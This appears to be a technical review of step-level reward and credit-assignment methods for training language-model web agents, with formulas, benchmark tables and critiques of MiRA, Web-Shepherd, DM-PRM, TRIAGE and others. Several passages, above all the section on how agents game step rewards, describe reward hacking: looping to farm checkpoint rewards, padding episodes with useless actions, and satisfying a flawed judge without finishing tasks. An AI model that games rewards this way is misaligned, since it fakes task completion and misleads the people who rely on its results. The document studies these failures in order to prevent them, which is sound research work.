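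$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\sum_{t \in \tau^+} r_t - \sum_{t \in \tau^-} r_t\right)$$

The function σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training raises the successful episode's total relative to the failed one's. If both episodes begin with the same search on the same page, that search contributes equally to both totals and cancels, so the loss does not penalize it for a later mistake.

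This protection ends once the episodes diverge. If the agent reaches the sorted list by different routes, the histories differ, and the loss can lower the reward for a correct sort click because the episode later failed. As in SPA-RL, the training signal applies to totals, and the model has to learn how to divide each total among the steps from patterns across many episodes.

The policy update standardises the step rewards over all steps in the rollout group and adds the result to the usual episode-level advantage. The method doesn't need two episodes to reach the same page, so it can be used in SOTOPIA, a simulator of social conversations where exact states rarely recur. With GPT-4o as the conversation partner, iStar raised a Llama-3.1-8B agent's score for achieving its goals in hard scenarios from 6.68 to 7.16 out of 10.

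On WebShop, Liu and colleagues combined iStar with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each episode with the average of the others in its group. Qwen2.5-7B reached 86.5% with this combination, compared with 77.4% for RLOO alone and 84.1% for GiGPO. PPO scored 78.2% and GRPO 80.1%, so PPO's critic again made little difference at this size. Liu and colleagues report the best validation score from each run, so all these results are somewhat optimistic. With the 1.5B model, iStar reached 80.5% and GiGPO 72.7%, but each figure comes from a single run.

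They also tested two other ways of using the learned rewards:

| Training, one run each | WebShop | Visual Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO with the outcome only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Step rewards added to the episode reward | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Separate reward for every token | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| iStar | 89.1% | 93.0% |

In the second row, the step rewards are combined with the outcome reward before advantages are calculated. Liu and colleagues conclude that calculating the two advantages separately and then combining them works better. Scale may explain part of the difference. With β at 0.05, raising an action's probability from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a step reward of only 0.02, compared with an outcome reward of 1. Standardising the step rewards separately gives them an influence comparable to that of the outcome reward.

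Token-level rewards divide credit more finely than step-level rewards. Each agent step in these experiments contains written reasoning and an action, up to 512 tokens in total. Scoring each token separately can reward one word and penalize another in the same decision, while a single reward per step averages out some of that noise. PRIME, an earlier method with token-level rewards, fluctuated more during training and reached 81.5% on WebShop over three runs.

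The gap in the table probably overstates the benefit of scoring whole steps. The iStar run in the table reached 89.1%, but iStar averaged 86.5% over three runs. With that average, the lead over the token-level version would be 4.5 points instead of 7.1. The extra model also needs memory and training time, as a critic does.

### What happens before the first success

Suppose an agent has never completed a product return. It can find the order, open the return form and fill in nine of ten fields correctly, but it always chooses an invalid reason in the last field. If these failures are the only training data, a critic learns to predict 0 for every page. AgentPRM learns to assign no promise to any step, SPA-RL learns contributions that add up to 0, and iStar has no successful episode to prefer over the failed ones. The data gives these methods no basis for crediting the nine correct fields.

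A learned model can draw on success at other tasks. If the agent has completed exchange forms on the same site, the model may rate the return form as a promising page even when every attempt at the return fails. GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO can't transfer credit between tasks, because they only compare attempts at the same task. How well a learned model transfers credit depends on how similar the tasks are, and similar forms can have different rules.

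Errors in the outcome scores also carry over to the learned step scores. If a judge regularly accepts an unfinished form, the critic will assign high values to pages that lead to unfinished forms. Information about the nine correct fields has to come from another source, such as checkpoints within the task that the critic can train on.

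## Can checkpoints within a task earn reward?

In the product-return example, a developer could treat finding the order and opening the return form as checkpoints, also called subgoals or milestones, and reward the agent for reaching them. The agent could then learn something before its first success. But it might learn to collect checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the task. If the Coca-Cola agent earns 0.3 each time it reaches the sorted list, it can sort, go back and sort again. Five visits would earn it 1.5, more than the 1.3 for sorting once and completing the purchase.

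### Rewards that cancel out

Potential-based reward shaping removes the incentive to go round in circles. The developer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that represents how far the task has advanced, and adds the change in potential to the ordinary reward:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

If the potential is 0 on the search page, 1/3 on the results page and 2/3 on the sorted list, with no discounting, then sorting earns 1/3 and going back to the results page loses 1/3. An agent that repeats this loop therefore earns nothing from it.

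The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential drops to 0 when the episode ends, the checkpoint rewards sum to −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) for every episode that starts on the same page. This shifts every policy's average return by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Without the drop to 0, an agent that gives up on the sorted list would keep the 2/3 it earned along the way.

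The Google DeepMind paper on subgoals by Wang and colleagues, whose definition of a state appeared near the start, reproduces a proof of this in terms of Q, the value of an action. One learner uses the shaped rewards and starts with Q at 0. Another uses the ordinary rewards and starts with Q equal to the potential. After any number of updates, their values differ by exactly Φ(s):

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

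Φ(s) is the same for every action on a page, so both learners prefer the same action. Shaping therefore amounts to starting with a guess about the value of each page. The quality of that guess affects how fast the agent learns but doesn't change the best policy.

Shaping would not help GRPO. The added rewards have the same total in every attempt at a task, so they cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group average. Shaping needs a method that credits steps separately, for example with a critic.

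### How MiRA turns subgoals into a potential

MiRA (Milestoning your Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Agent), the method in the DeepMind paper, learns its potential from subgoals. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the task and a screenshot of the first page, then writes a short list of subgoals (exactly four in the paper's printed prompt). For the task of finding the cheapest Nintendo Switch card holder with room for at least 15 cards, the subgoals are to search for card holders, filter by capacity, sort by price and select the first item. Gemini also checks at each step which subgoals the agent has completed.

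A completed subgoal marks progress at one moment only, so MiRA fills in the steps between. If there are K subgoals, and the agent completes number j at step t<sub>j</sub> and the next at step t<sub>j+1</sub>, the progress label for a step t between them is

$$p_t^* = \frac{1}{K}\left(j + \frac{t-t_j}{t_{j+1}-t_j}\right)$$

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a successful nine-step episode that has three subgoals. The agent completes the first subgoal at step 2 and the second at step 4. The checker accepts the third at step 6, but the agent keeps scrolling and verifying until step 9. MiRA extends the final segment of progress to the end of the episode so that these last steps also earn some reward.

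| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress label | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

A model called the potential critic then learns to predict these labels from the task, the current page and the earlier actions. It is a copy of Gemma3-12B, the open model that also serves as the agent, with extra layers that output a number between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues first trained it on two other agents' attempts at 1,237 tasks, keeping only successful episodes that had fewer than 15 steps and no long loops. The potential critic keeps learning from the new agent's episodes during reinforcement learning.

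With P as its prediction, the reward for a step becomes

$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\left[P(s_{t+1})-P(s_t)\right], \qquad \alpha = 0.3$$

If the predictions match the labels in the example, each of the first four steps earns 0.05 and each of the last five earns 0.02. A pointless scroll at step 1 would earn as much as the click that completes the subgoal at step 2. The labels therefore divide credit between two checkpoints as evenly as GRPO does over a whole episode, although the critic can partly correct this by learning from many episodes.

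MiRA also has a separate success critic like WebRL's. Like WebRL, it mixes the TD error with the final result, but it calculates both from the shaped rewards.

### Results on WebArena-Lite

As in WebRL, each training phase adds new tasks similar to those the agent has just failed. All the agents in the table use Gemma3-12B, which solved 6.4% of the tasks before any training. The three reinforcement learning methods start from the same imitation-trained agent.

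| Training | All tasks | GitLab | Shop administration | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.9% | 40.0% | 42.9% | 23.1% |
| DigiRL | 33.3% | 46.7% | 37.1% | 34.6% |
| WebRL | 35.1% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 30.8% |
| MiRA | 43.0% | 56.7% | 54.3% | 30.8% |

MiRA solves about 13 more of the 165 tasks than WebRL. Most of the gain comes from GitLab, the shop and its administration pages, where tasks often follow a fixed procedure. MiRA does no better than WebRL on the map site.

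The 43.0% score leads within this paper, but WebAgent-R1 reached 44.8% with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and no subgoals. When Wang and colleagues ran the published WebRL model, it scored 38.8%, compared with the 42.4% reported in the WebRL paper, so differences in testing alone can change a score by several points.

The ablations give better evidence about the checkpoints. They average three runs each, and the rates below are approximate readings after the sixth phase.

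| Version of MiRA | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43% |
| Without the potential critic | 35% |
| Advantage from the one-step TD error only | 37% |
| Policy update by KL divergence | 33% |

Removing the potential critic lowers the agent's score by about eight points, to WebRL's level. The version that relies on one-step TD errors fell at first to about 25%, below its starting point, because the success critic was still poor and nothing corrected its mistakes. In the last row, a KL version replaces MiRA's usual policy update. The usual update can make a bad action less likely, whereas the KL version can only make recorded actions more likely, to varying degrees.

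In the last phase, the agent's chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts was also 7.5 percentage points higher with the subgoal components than without them. So the shaping did more than make the agent succeed more consistently at tasks it could already complete occasionally.

The scale α needed care:

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

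Wang and colleagues say these figures come from a held-out validation set from WebArena-Lite. But all five rates correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 165, the size of the full test set. The team may therefore have tuned α on the test tasks, which would make the 43.0% somewhat inflated.

### Does MiRA keep the cancellation?

MiRA departs from the strict shaping formula in several ways. Wang and colleagues are therefore right to concede that it follows a looser, practical form of shaping, although they write elsewhere in the paper that the subgoal rewards do not bias the agent away from the real task.

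Its shaping term has no γ, although training discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Suppose sorting raises the potential by 1/3 and going back lowers it by 1/3. Sorting earns 0.1, and going back one step later loses 0.1, which discounting reduces to 0.09, so each round trip gains 0.01. This flaw is minor because delaying a success by two steps reduces its discounted reward by 0.19, so the loop benefits only an agent that has little chance of succeeding.

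The end of the episode is more worrying because MiRA's formula doesn't drop the potential to 0 there, so an agent that fails on a promising page keeps the reward it earned on the way. For example, two routes might start from the same page. Route A succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise ends on a page with potential 0. Route B succeeds only 20% of the time but otherwise ends on a page with potential 0.9. Ignoring discounting and a constant that both share, A is worth 0.3 × 1.3, or 0.39, and B is worth 0.2 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 0.27, or about 0.48, so the shaped reward favours B even though it succeeds less often.

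Wang and colleagues present MiRA's separate success critic as a safeguard. Under strict shaping, a critic would learn the shaped returns, and its predictions would cancel the added rewards as they became accurate. MiRA's success critic learns only from outcomes, so its predictions don't cancel the added rewards. If a click raises the potential from 1/3 to 2/3 without changing the chance of success, the click's TD error still includes +0.1, however accurate the critic is.

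Any fixed potential preserves the best policy, even a learned one that is wildly wrong. But MiRA keeps retraining its potential critic, so the same click can earn different rewards in different phases.

A biased reward may still be useful if it helps the agent learn, as it evidently did at α = 0.3. At 0.5 and 0.8, the agent did worse than with no shaping. Wang and colleagues suggest that it was pursuing subgoal progress at the expense of the task, but the drop alone does not prove this, because strict shaping could also disrupt training if its scale were too large.

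The agent's mistakes also changed. According to the paper's automatic failure analyser, MiRA's agent got stuck in about 21% of episodes, compared with 25% for WebRL and 33% after imitation, but it stopped with a wrong result in about 31%. Wang and colleagues saw more wrong results of this kind in all their trained agents, and they blame a judge that often accepts the right final page without checking the answer. The potential that MiRA never takes back could add to the problem.

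### Only successful episodes supply progress labels

MiRA discards the progress labels of failed episodes. Wang and colleagues reason that these episodes contain detours and early exits that do not represent real progress. The policy still trains on the failed episodes, and the potential critic scores their pages. A good step in a failed episode can therefore earn reward if it resembles a step from a successful one.

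In the failed purchase of 6 cans instead of 12, WebRL's formula gave the correct sort click a credit of −0.15. Shaping could add a potential that rises by 0.25 with each of four subgoals: search, sort, open the product and add it to the cart. If MiRA weights its two estimates equally, as WebRL does, and there is no discounting, the credit for sorting rises to 0, while the real mistake, choosing the wrong pack size, still gets about −0.69.

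In this example, only the success critic detects the mistake. The potential critic has never trained on a failed episode, so it may well score the wrong pack in the cart as full progress. Its training labels also always rise from one step to the next, and its input includes the list of earlier actions, so it could lower its training error by predicting more progress for longer lists.

For the product return that never succeeds, the checker could confirm in every attempt that the agent found the order and opened the form. MiRA would discard those labels because it filters failed episodes out of the potential critic's training data. The agent would have to rely on what the potential critic had learned from similar forms in other tasks, which is the same kind of transfer that an ordinary critic offers. None of the paper's ablations trains the potential critic on failed episodes, so it remains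 unclear whether the filter improves training or harms it.

### How well do the subgoals predict success?

Wang and colleagues compared subgoal completion with final outcomes in episodes from an agent trained with MiRA. When the agent completed every subgoal, it succeeded at the task 79% of the time (precision). It completed every subgoal in only 60% of the successful episodes (recall).

The other 40% of successes missed at least one subgoal. Wang and colleagues attribute this to valid routes that skip a subgoal. For instance, an agent that reaches the sorted list by editing the page's address never clicks the sort button. Some of the misses may instead come from checker errors or from episodes wrongly counted as successes. A rule that rewarded only episodes completing every subgoal would reject all of this 40%. The missed subgoals also complicate MiRA's labels, because the formula needs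 a completion time for every subgoal.

A partial count of completed subgoals is more useful. Its AUROC was 0.84, which means that in a random pair of one successful and one failed episode, the successful one has the larger share of completed subgoals about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. This supports a graded reward better than an all-or-nothing one. It is weaker evidence about individual steps, because the last subgoal is often nearly the task itself, such as "Submit the post", and may account for much of the ranking.

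When developers control the site, a program can check whether an agent has reached some milestones without using a language model. Chung and colleagues' benchmark, WebStep, has ten websites that run on an explicit model of the site's contents and of what each action changes. A coding agent drafted these models from recordings of work on live sites, and people reviewed them. The benchmark uses the models to evaluate agents, but they could also supply checkpoint rewards. This method doesn't work for a shop whose database the developer can't read.

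### Web-Shepherd: a scorer with a checklist

MiRA's checker has to call a large commercial model for each episode. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, trained small open process reward models, with 3 or 8 billion parameters, to both write the checklist and judge each step against it.

It first turns the user's instruction into a checklist, usually of three to five items. The items are deliberately coarse. Setting filter A and then filter B becomes a single item about filtering, so that the order does not matter. When the agent proposes an action, Web-Shepherd reads the page, the history and the agent's stated reasoning, writes a short assessment, and marks each item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". The score comes from the probabilities it gives to those words:

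$$r(o,a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[P_l(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\right]$$

Here o is the page, a is the action and L is the number of items. Web-Shepherd samples five assessments and averages their scores. In an invented example, an agent has searched for cola and can either sort by price or go to the next page. For sorting, the four items (search, sort, open the right product, add it to the cart) might contribute 0.95, 0.85, 0.10 and 0, for a score of 0.475. For the next page, they might contribute 0.95, 0.05, 0.10 and 0, for a score of 0.275, so the agent would sort.

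For the training data, annotators wrote and carried out 851 tasks on 50 websites, which gave 9,473 correct actions. For each of these, Kim and colleagues used several models to generate actions for the same page and kept up to five different ones as wrong actions, 30,960 in all. GPT-4o wrote the checklists from the instructions and the human demonstrations.

This brings back a problem with recorded routes, because the labels are less flexible about routes than the checklist is. An action that differs from the annotator's may be just as good, such as typing straight into a search box instead of clicking on it first. Kim and colleagues used rules to remove the obvious cases, but they acknowledge that they can't guarantee the remaining actions are wrong.

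### Three measures of a step scorer

Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench to test such scorers. It has 776 steps from 220 tasks, and at each step a scorer has to rank the correct action above four wrong ones.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the correct action's position, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 1/2. Step accuracy is the share of steps at which the correct action comes first. Trajectory accuracy is the share of whole tasks in which it comes first at every step. Random ranking would give an MRR of about 46% and a step accuracy of 20%. The next table covers the 69 steps drawn from 20 WebArena tasks, with checklists supplied by the benchmark.

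| Scorer | MRR | Step accuracy | Trajectory accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 34.4% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 60.0% | 39.1% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o, no checklist | 59.2% | 37.7% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o, with checklist | 69.7% | 53.6% | 15.0% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 91.1% | 85.5% | 60.0% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 97.8% | 95.7% | 85.0% |

The checklist helped both general models, but training on the task helped far more. When Web-Shepherd 8B wrote its own checklists, its trajectory accuracy was still 80%. On Mind2Web, an older collection of recorded web tasks, its trajectory accuracy ranged from 51% to 61% with the supplied checklists.

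GPT-4o-mini did worse than chance without a checklist. One likely reason is that it had suggested some of the wrong actions itself, so it had to reject actions it would have taken. This makes the benchmark harder for GPT-4o-mini than for a model that supplied no wrong answers.

Trajectory accuracy depends on task length. The WebArena tasks here average only 3.5 steps. If errors were independent, a scorer that is right at 95.7% of steps would get every step right in about 86% of tasks of that length, but in only about 64% of ten-step tasks.

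### Using the scores to choose actions

Kim and colleagues then used Web-Shepherd to guide agents on WebArena-Lite. At each page, the agent sampled 20 responses, Web-Shepherd rated the five most frequent actions, and the agent carried out the highest-rated one.

| Scorer | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64% | 31.52% |
| GPT-4o-mini with checklist | 24.24% | 26.67% |
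| Web-Shepherd 3B | 32.12% | 36.97% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.55% | 39.39% |

With the 8B scorer, the weaker agent solved 18 more tasks and outperformed GPT-4o without a scorer. A poor scorer can make an agent worse. The GPT-4o agent solved eight fewer tasks when GPT-4o-mini chose its actions. Checkpoints can also help without a trained scorer if the agent is strong enough to check its own progress. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 23.0% to 32.1% when it kept a list of subgoals and reviewed it before each action.

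The agents in Kim and colleagues' test never return to an action they passed over. WebOperator, the system by Dihan and colleagues that revisits earlier pages in a separate tab, uses step scores to search more widely. It ranks untried actions by estimated reward and safety, then follows the most promising one, even if that means going back. WebRewardBench tests whether a scorer can rank five actions on one page, but a tree search also has to compare actions on different pages, such as "sort by price" on one and "open the product" on another. A checklist score suits this fairly well because it measures overall progress on the same scale everywhere. But the search only improves the choice of actions in the current task and does not change the agent's model.

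Kim and colleagues did not use Web-Shepherd to train an agent, leaving that for later because of the computing required. They report that success rates were higher when Web-Shepherd's scores for the final step were higher relative to those for earlier steps. GPT-4o-mini's scores did not show this pattern. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, since choosing among five actions gives an agent far fewer opportunities to exploit a scorer's errors than thousands of training updates do. In *OpenWebRL*, an agent learned to satisfy a flawed judge without completing its tasks.

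The score counts checklist items that the agent completed earlier, so an agent that has finished half the checklist gets about 0.5 for every further step, including a pointless scroll. Training on the raw score would therefore reward unnecessary steps. Training on the change in the score would avoid this. It would also come close to potential-based shaping if the new score were discounted before the old one was subtracted, and if the score were set to 0 at the end of the episode.

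On desktop software, *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) scores the steps of completed episodes and uses those scores during training to adjust the GRPO advantage, with a coefficient of 0.5.

### Newer scorers for web steps

Kim and colleagues list three frequent causes of error in Web-Shepherd: misjudging what an action will do, misreading the current page, and inventing checklist items. In one case, Web-Shepherd gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information. In others, the checklist required a filter that the site did not have, so no agent could complete that item.

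*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) addresses the first of these errors. A separate model predicts what the page will be like after each of two candidate actions, and the scorer receives both predictions before choosing. The predictions improved the scorer's choices when its base model and training data were held fixed. They also worked better than predictions from WebWorld-8B, a model trained to generate the next page. The scorer outperformed Web-Shepherd and was competitive with WebArbiter, another scorer from 2026.

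*WebArbiter* replaces the fixed checklist with principles that its scorer generates for each situation. The scorer reasons from these principles in writing, then decides which action is better. It is first trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct decisions, which can correct errors it copied from that model.

The same paper introduced WebPRMBench, a broader test with 1,150 comparisons from four web environments. The 7-billion-parameter WebArbiter beat GPT-5, the strongest of the other models tested, by 9.1 points. When used to guide agents on WebArena-Lite, it beat the best earlier web scorer by up to 7.2 points. Steps can therefore be judged well without a fixed list of checkpoints. However, a verdict between two actions gives less to train on than a progress score, because it identifies the better action on the current page but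 doesn't measure how far either one advances the task.

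## Can each step be judged directly, by rules or by a general-purpose model?

The agent that always picks an invalid reason on the return form has never succeeded, so it gets no credit from outcomes for the nine fields it fills in correctly. A judge that looks at each step could still mark those fields as correct. The simplest such judge is a program that checks whether each action worked.

### Rules that check whether an action worked

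Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpAgent*, trained web agents with a program of this kind, partly on live websites. After each action, the program goes through five checks and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If the browser could not carry out the action, the step gets a penalty.
2. If the page's address changed, the step gets 0.
3. If a click or hover landed on a working control, such as a button or link, the step gets 0.
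4. If the screen looks exactly the same as before, the step gets a penalty.
5. Otherwise, a vision-language model compares the screenshots from before and after. The step gets 0 if the model sees progress and a penalty if it does not.

The penalty is tiny, for example −0.001. A separate judge, based on the one that Xue and colleagues built, scores the finished episode.

These checks need no access to a site's database, and most take almost no computation. But an action can work without advancing the task. Clicking "add to cart" beside the sponsored lemonade gets the same 0 as adding the right cola, because the button works. Opening the wrong product also gets a 0, because the address changes. The vision-language model judges progress only when the first four checks are inconclusive, as when the agent scrolls.

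On 87 live websites outside the training data, reinforcement learning raised the average score of a 72-billion-parameter model from 2.01 to 3.56 out of 5. The same kind of judge supplied the training reward and these test scores, so part of the gain may come from learning what the judge scores highly. On WebArena, a more independent test, the share of tasks that a 32-billion-parameter model solved at least once in five attempts rose from 27.4% to 38.1%. That model had trained on the test tasks, though without seeing their answers.

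Guo and colleagues don't report a run without the step rules, so their results don't show how much the rules contributed. Their best-known result, 71.6% on WebArena, doesn't test the rules either, because it comes from a four-part system that runs mostly on Gemini 3 Pro with tips written for each site.

### How agents game step rewards

OpAgent's rules can only take reward away. If every working click earned a point, an agent could collect points by clicking around. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives this reason for using only penalties with command-line agents. Its rules penalise an agent for running a command that does nothing or for running the same command a third time in a row.

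Using only penalties does not solve the problem if the training method standardises the scores afterwards. Suppose 60% of the steps in a rollout group pass a rule. After standardisation, each passing step gets +0.82 and each failing step gets −1.22, whether the rule scored them 1 and 0 or 0 and −1. A passing step therefore earns positive credit whether or not it helps.

Fan and colleagues used a rule to score each step in ALFWorld: 0 if the step had no effect, was invalid, or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. Training quickly removed the failed actions, but the agent spent more of its steps looking around, checking what it was carrying and examining objects, which scored 1 but did nothing to complete the task. After 60 iterations, the agent solved 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for ordinary GRPO. Each figure comes from one run, but the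 change in behaviour makes the cause of the gap fairly clear.

Agents can use the same trick on web forms. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with reinforcement learning, warns that an agent rewarded for each field it fills will keep filling fields without submitting the form. The guide recommends rewarding intermediate steps only when the agent reaches the real goal. *OpenReward* (2025) tested this kind of condition on a model that looks up evidence before judging long answers, rewarding lookups only when the final judgement was correct. Without the condition, the model searched too much, and with no reward for lookups, it searched too little.

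If step rewards are gated on final success and every attempt at the product return fails, the nine correct fields again receive no reward. Rewarding steps in failed episodes requires a judge that can distinguish actions that advance the task from those that merely execute without error.

### Asking one question about each step

Fan and colleagues used a general-purpose decision model, Jev 1.13, to judge each step. They call the method DM-PRM (decision-model process reward model). Jev 1.13 answers yes/no questions with a probability. For each step, it receives the task and a log of the episode, and is asked whether the step made progress towards completing the task. It is not trained on step labels or on the environment.

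The probability p<sub>i,k</sub> for step k of episode i becomes a credit by comparison with all the steps in the rollout group:

$$c_{i,k} = \frac{p_{i,k}-\mu_x}{\max(\sigma_x,\,0.1)}, \qquad A_{i,k} = A^{\text{RL}}_{i,k} + w\,c_{i,k}$$

Here μ<sub>x</sub> and σ<sub>x</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities for task x, A<sup>RL</sup> is the advantage from GRPO or another method, and w sets the weight of the credit. The minimum of 0.1 stops the formula from magnifying trivial differences when all the steps score about the same.

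If all eight attempts fail, GRPO's advantage is 0 and the credit determines the direction of the update. In one such ALFWorld group, the steps that reached or opened the fridge and microwave or picked up the potato all scored high, while actions that did nothing scored near zero. Across the nine all-failed groups in the first iteration, Fan and colleagues found that steps that went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object made up 21% of all steps but 93% of the top tenth by credit.

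This shows that the decision model distinguishes activity from idling. It is weaker evidence that the model recognises which object the task needs, but a separate test measured this before training. Taking an object named in the task scored 0.92 on average, and taking any other object scored 0.07.

### When accurate scores teach the agent not to buy

The decision model gives low scores to an untrained WebShop agent's purchases, which is reasonable because most are wrong. But comparing these scores with those of all other steps produces a misleading training signal. The table shows average scores from the first training iteration, when the average over all steps was 0.20. The credits are based on an assumed standard deviation of 0.25.

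| Action | Average score | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the search page | 0.47 | +1.08 |
| Search | 0.46 | +1.04 |
| Open a product | 0.25 | +0.20 |
| Select an option | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| Buy | 0.08 | −0.48 |

In a pilot run with this comparison, the number of episodes ending in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three iterations.

Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind in the group, such as purchases with purchases and searches with searches. Suppose a group contains three purchases with scores of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30. Compared with all steps in the group, the purchases receive credits of −0.72, −0.64 and +0.40, which add up to −0.96 and push the agent away from buying. Compared with their own average of 0.12, they receive −0.40, −0.32 and +0.72, which add up to 0, so the agent learns to favour the most sensible purchase without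 being discouraged from buying in general.

The fix also removes information. If a group contains only one purchase, that purchase always gets 0 because it equals its own average. The credit also never favors buying over further browsing, so the agent has to learn when to stop browsing and buy from the final outcome. In ALFWorld, the actions that complete a task already scored above average, so Fan and colleagues kept the simpler comparison there. A developer can check which case applies by averaging the scores before the first update.

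### What the questions added

The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B with and without DM-PRM. The WebShop cells also give the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points. Every cell averages three runs except GRPO alone on WebShop (two) and GraphGPO alone on ALFWorld (one).

| Method | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with DM-PRM | ALFWorld, new rooms, alone | ALFWorld, new rooms, with DM-PRM |
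|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.1% ± 1.0 | 72.2% ± 0.7 | 63.7% | 92.9% |
| GiGPO | 66.1% ± 7.6 | 69.6% ± 4.1 | 86.6% | 93.5% |
| GraphGPO | 73.8% ± 3.3 | 75.9% ± 2.2 | 88.3% | 93.6% |

The gains over GRPO are large and consistent. On WebShop, the gains over GiGPO and GraphGPO are smaller than the spread between runs, so they could be due to chance. GraphGPO also ran in different software that shows the agent a fuller description of the page. There, GRPO with DM-PRM reached 74.9%, about the same as GraphGPO. Judging each step directly and merging episodes into a graph therefore give a small agent roughly the same performance on WebShop.

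The improvement came mostly from choosing the right product more often. With DM-PRM, GRPO ended 12.5% of test episodes with the wrong product, down from 25.7%. Episodes with no purchase rose from 4.7% to 7.2%.

Fan and colleagues also found a flaw in the standard WebShop set-up that probably affects many published results on this benchmark. The widely used training software shuffles the shopping requests differently for training and testing, so 91% of the test requests also occur in training. When they kept the test requests out of training, GRPO scored 69.2% and DM-PRM raised it to 77.0%, in one run each. That is a gain of 7.8 points, compared with 13.1 in the standard set-up.

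Scoring a 150-iteration ALFWorld run with these questions cost less than $20 and took under 2% of the training time. The runs with DM-PRM finished sooner than those with GRPO alone, because the agent learned to complete its tasks in fewer steps. On a set of comparable error-finding tests, using a leading language model as a judge cost tens to hundreds of times more than using the questions.

### What the judge knows and what it rewards

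The decision model can see from the last line of the log whether the episode succeeded, but in ALFWorld it mostly did not base its scores on that outcome. The kind of step explained 39% of the variation in scores and the outcome only 7%, and an action with no effect scored equally low in successful and failed episodes. Scoring every step high in a success and low in a failure would have reproduced the original credit assignment problem.

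Fan and colleagues report no such breakdown for WebShop, where the outcome probably matters more. Their question to the decision model there includes the statement that if the purchase matched the request, the agent had opened the right product and selected the right options. In two attempts at one task, opening the product and making the purchase both scored above 0.9 in the successful attempt and below 0.1 in the failed one. These scores may well be correct, since the product decides the result, but they depend on the outcome.

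The credit also lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, because DM-PRM's scores do not cancel over an episode. Fan and colleagues say the credit can change what the policy converges to.

Their ALFWorld results may show such a change. In familiar rooms, GRPO with DM-PRM solved more tasks than GiGPO (90.0% against 86.3%), but fewer within the first ten steps (53.4% against 62.9%). The question counts a visit to any promising new place as progress, which favours a thorough search over a quick one. GiGPO's discount favours speed, so the difference may be due as much to GiGPO as to DM-PRM.

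### Judging a step by its role

A judge can also work without knowing the outcome. In *TRIAGE* (2026), an open model with 8 billion parameters sees a step with up to five steps on either side and assigns it one of four roles. Each role has a fixed credit:

| Role | Example | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | Selecting the requested size | +1 |
| Useful exploration | A first search for the product | +0.5 |
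| No progress | A second click on "buy" after the purchase | −0.1 |
| Regression | Opening the wrong product, or selecting the same size again | −0.5 |

The method multiplies the credit by 0.2 in WebShop and ALFWorld, adds it to the GRPO advantage and rescales the results over the batch. The separate role for exploration matters because a search and a pointless click both leave the cart empty, so a score for progress alone could treat them alike.

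The correction is deliberately small. If two of eight attempts succeed, each step of a failed attempt starts at −0.58. A useful search in that attempt ends up at −0.48 before the rescaling, so the method still penalizes it, but slightly less. The search gets a positive value, +0.1, only if all eight attempts fail, because each step then starts at 0.

Small corrections helped. Each row of the WebShop results below averages ten runs for Qwen2.5-7B, with a spread of about two to three points between runs.

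| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.1% |
| GRPO, trained for twice as many steps | 73.4% |
| GiGPO | 74.3% |
| Same judge, one progress score instead of roles | 72.1% |
| TRIAGE without the regression penalty | 73.1% |
| TRIAGE without the exploration bonus | 75.5% |
| TRIAGE | 77.2% |
| TRIAGE, judge without written reasoning | 65.4% |

The judge makes each training step take about 1.9 times as long, but GRPO still did worse when given the extra time. Most of the benefit comes from penalising bad steps, including those in successful episodes. In one successful purchase, the agent chose the size, shape and colour, then clicked four more times on options it had already selected before it bought the item. GRPO rewards all of those clicks. On ALFWorld, TRIAGE and GiGPO scored about the same, at 87.5% and 87.8%.

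The last row shows that the results depend heavily on the judge. When the same 8-billion-parameter model judged steps without writing out its reasoning first, the agent performed worse than with GRPO alone. The model was especially bad at spotting regressions inside successful episodes. Its F1 score on them was 29%, compared with 86% when it reasoned first, measured against human labels for 135 steps.

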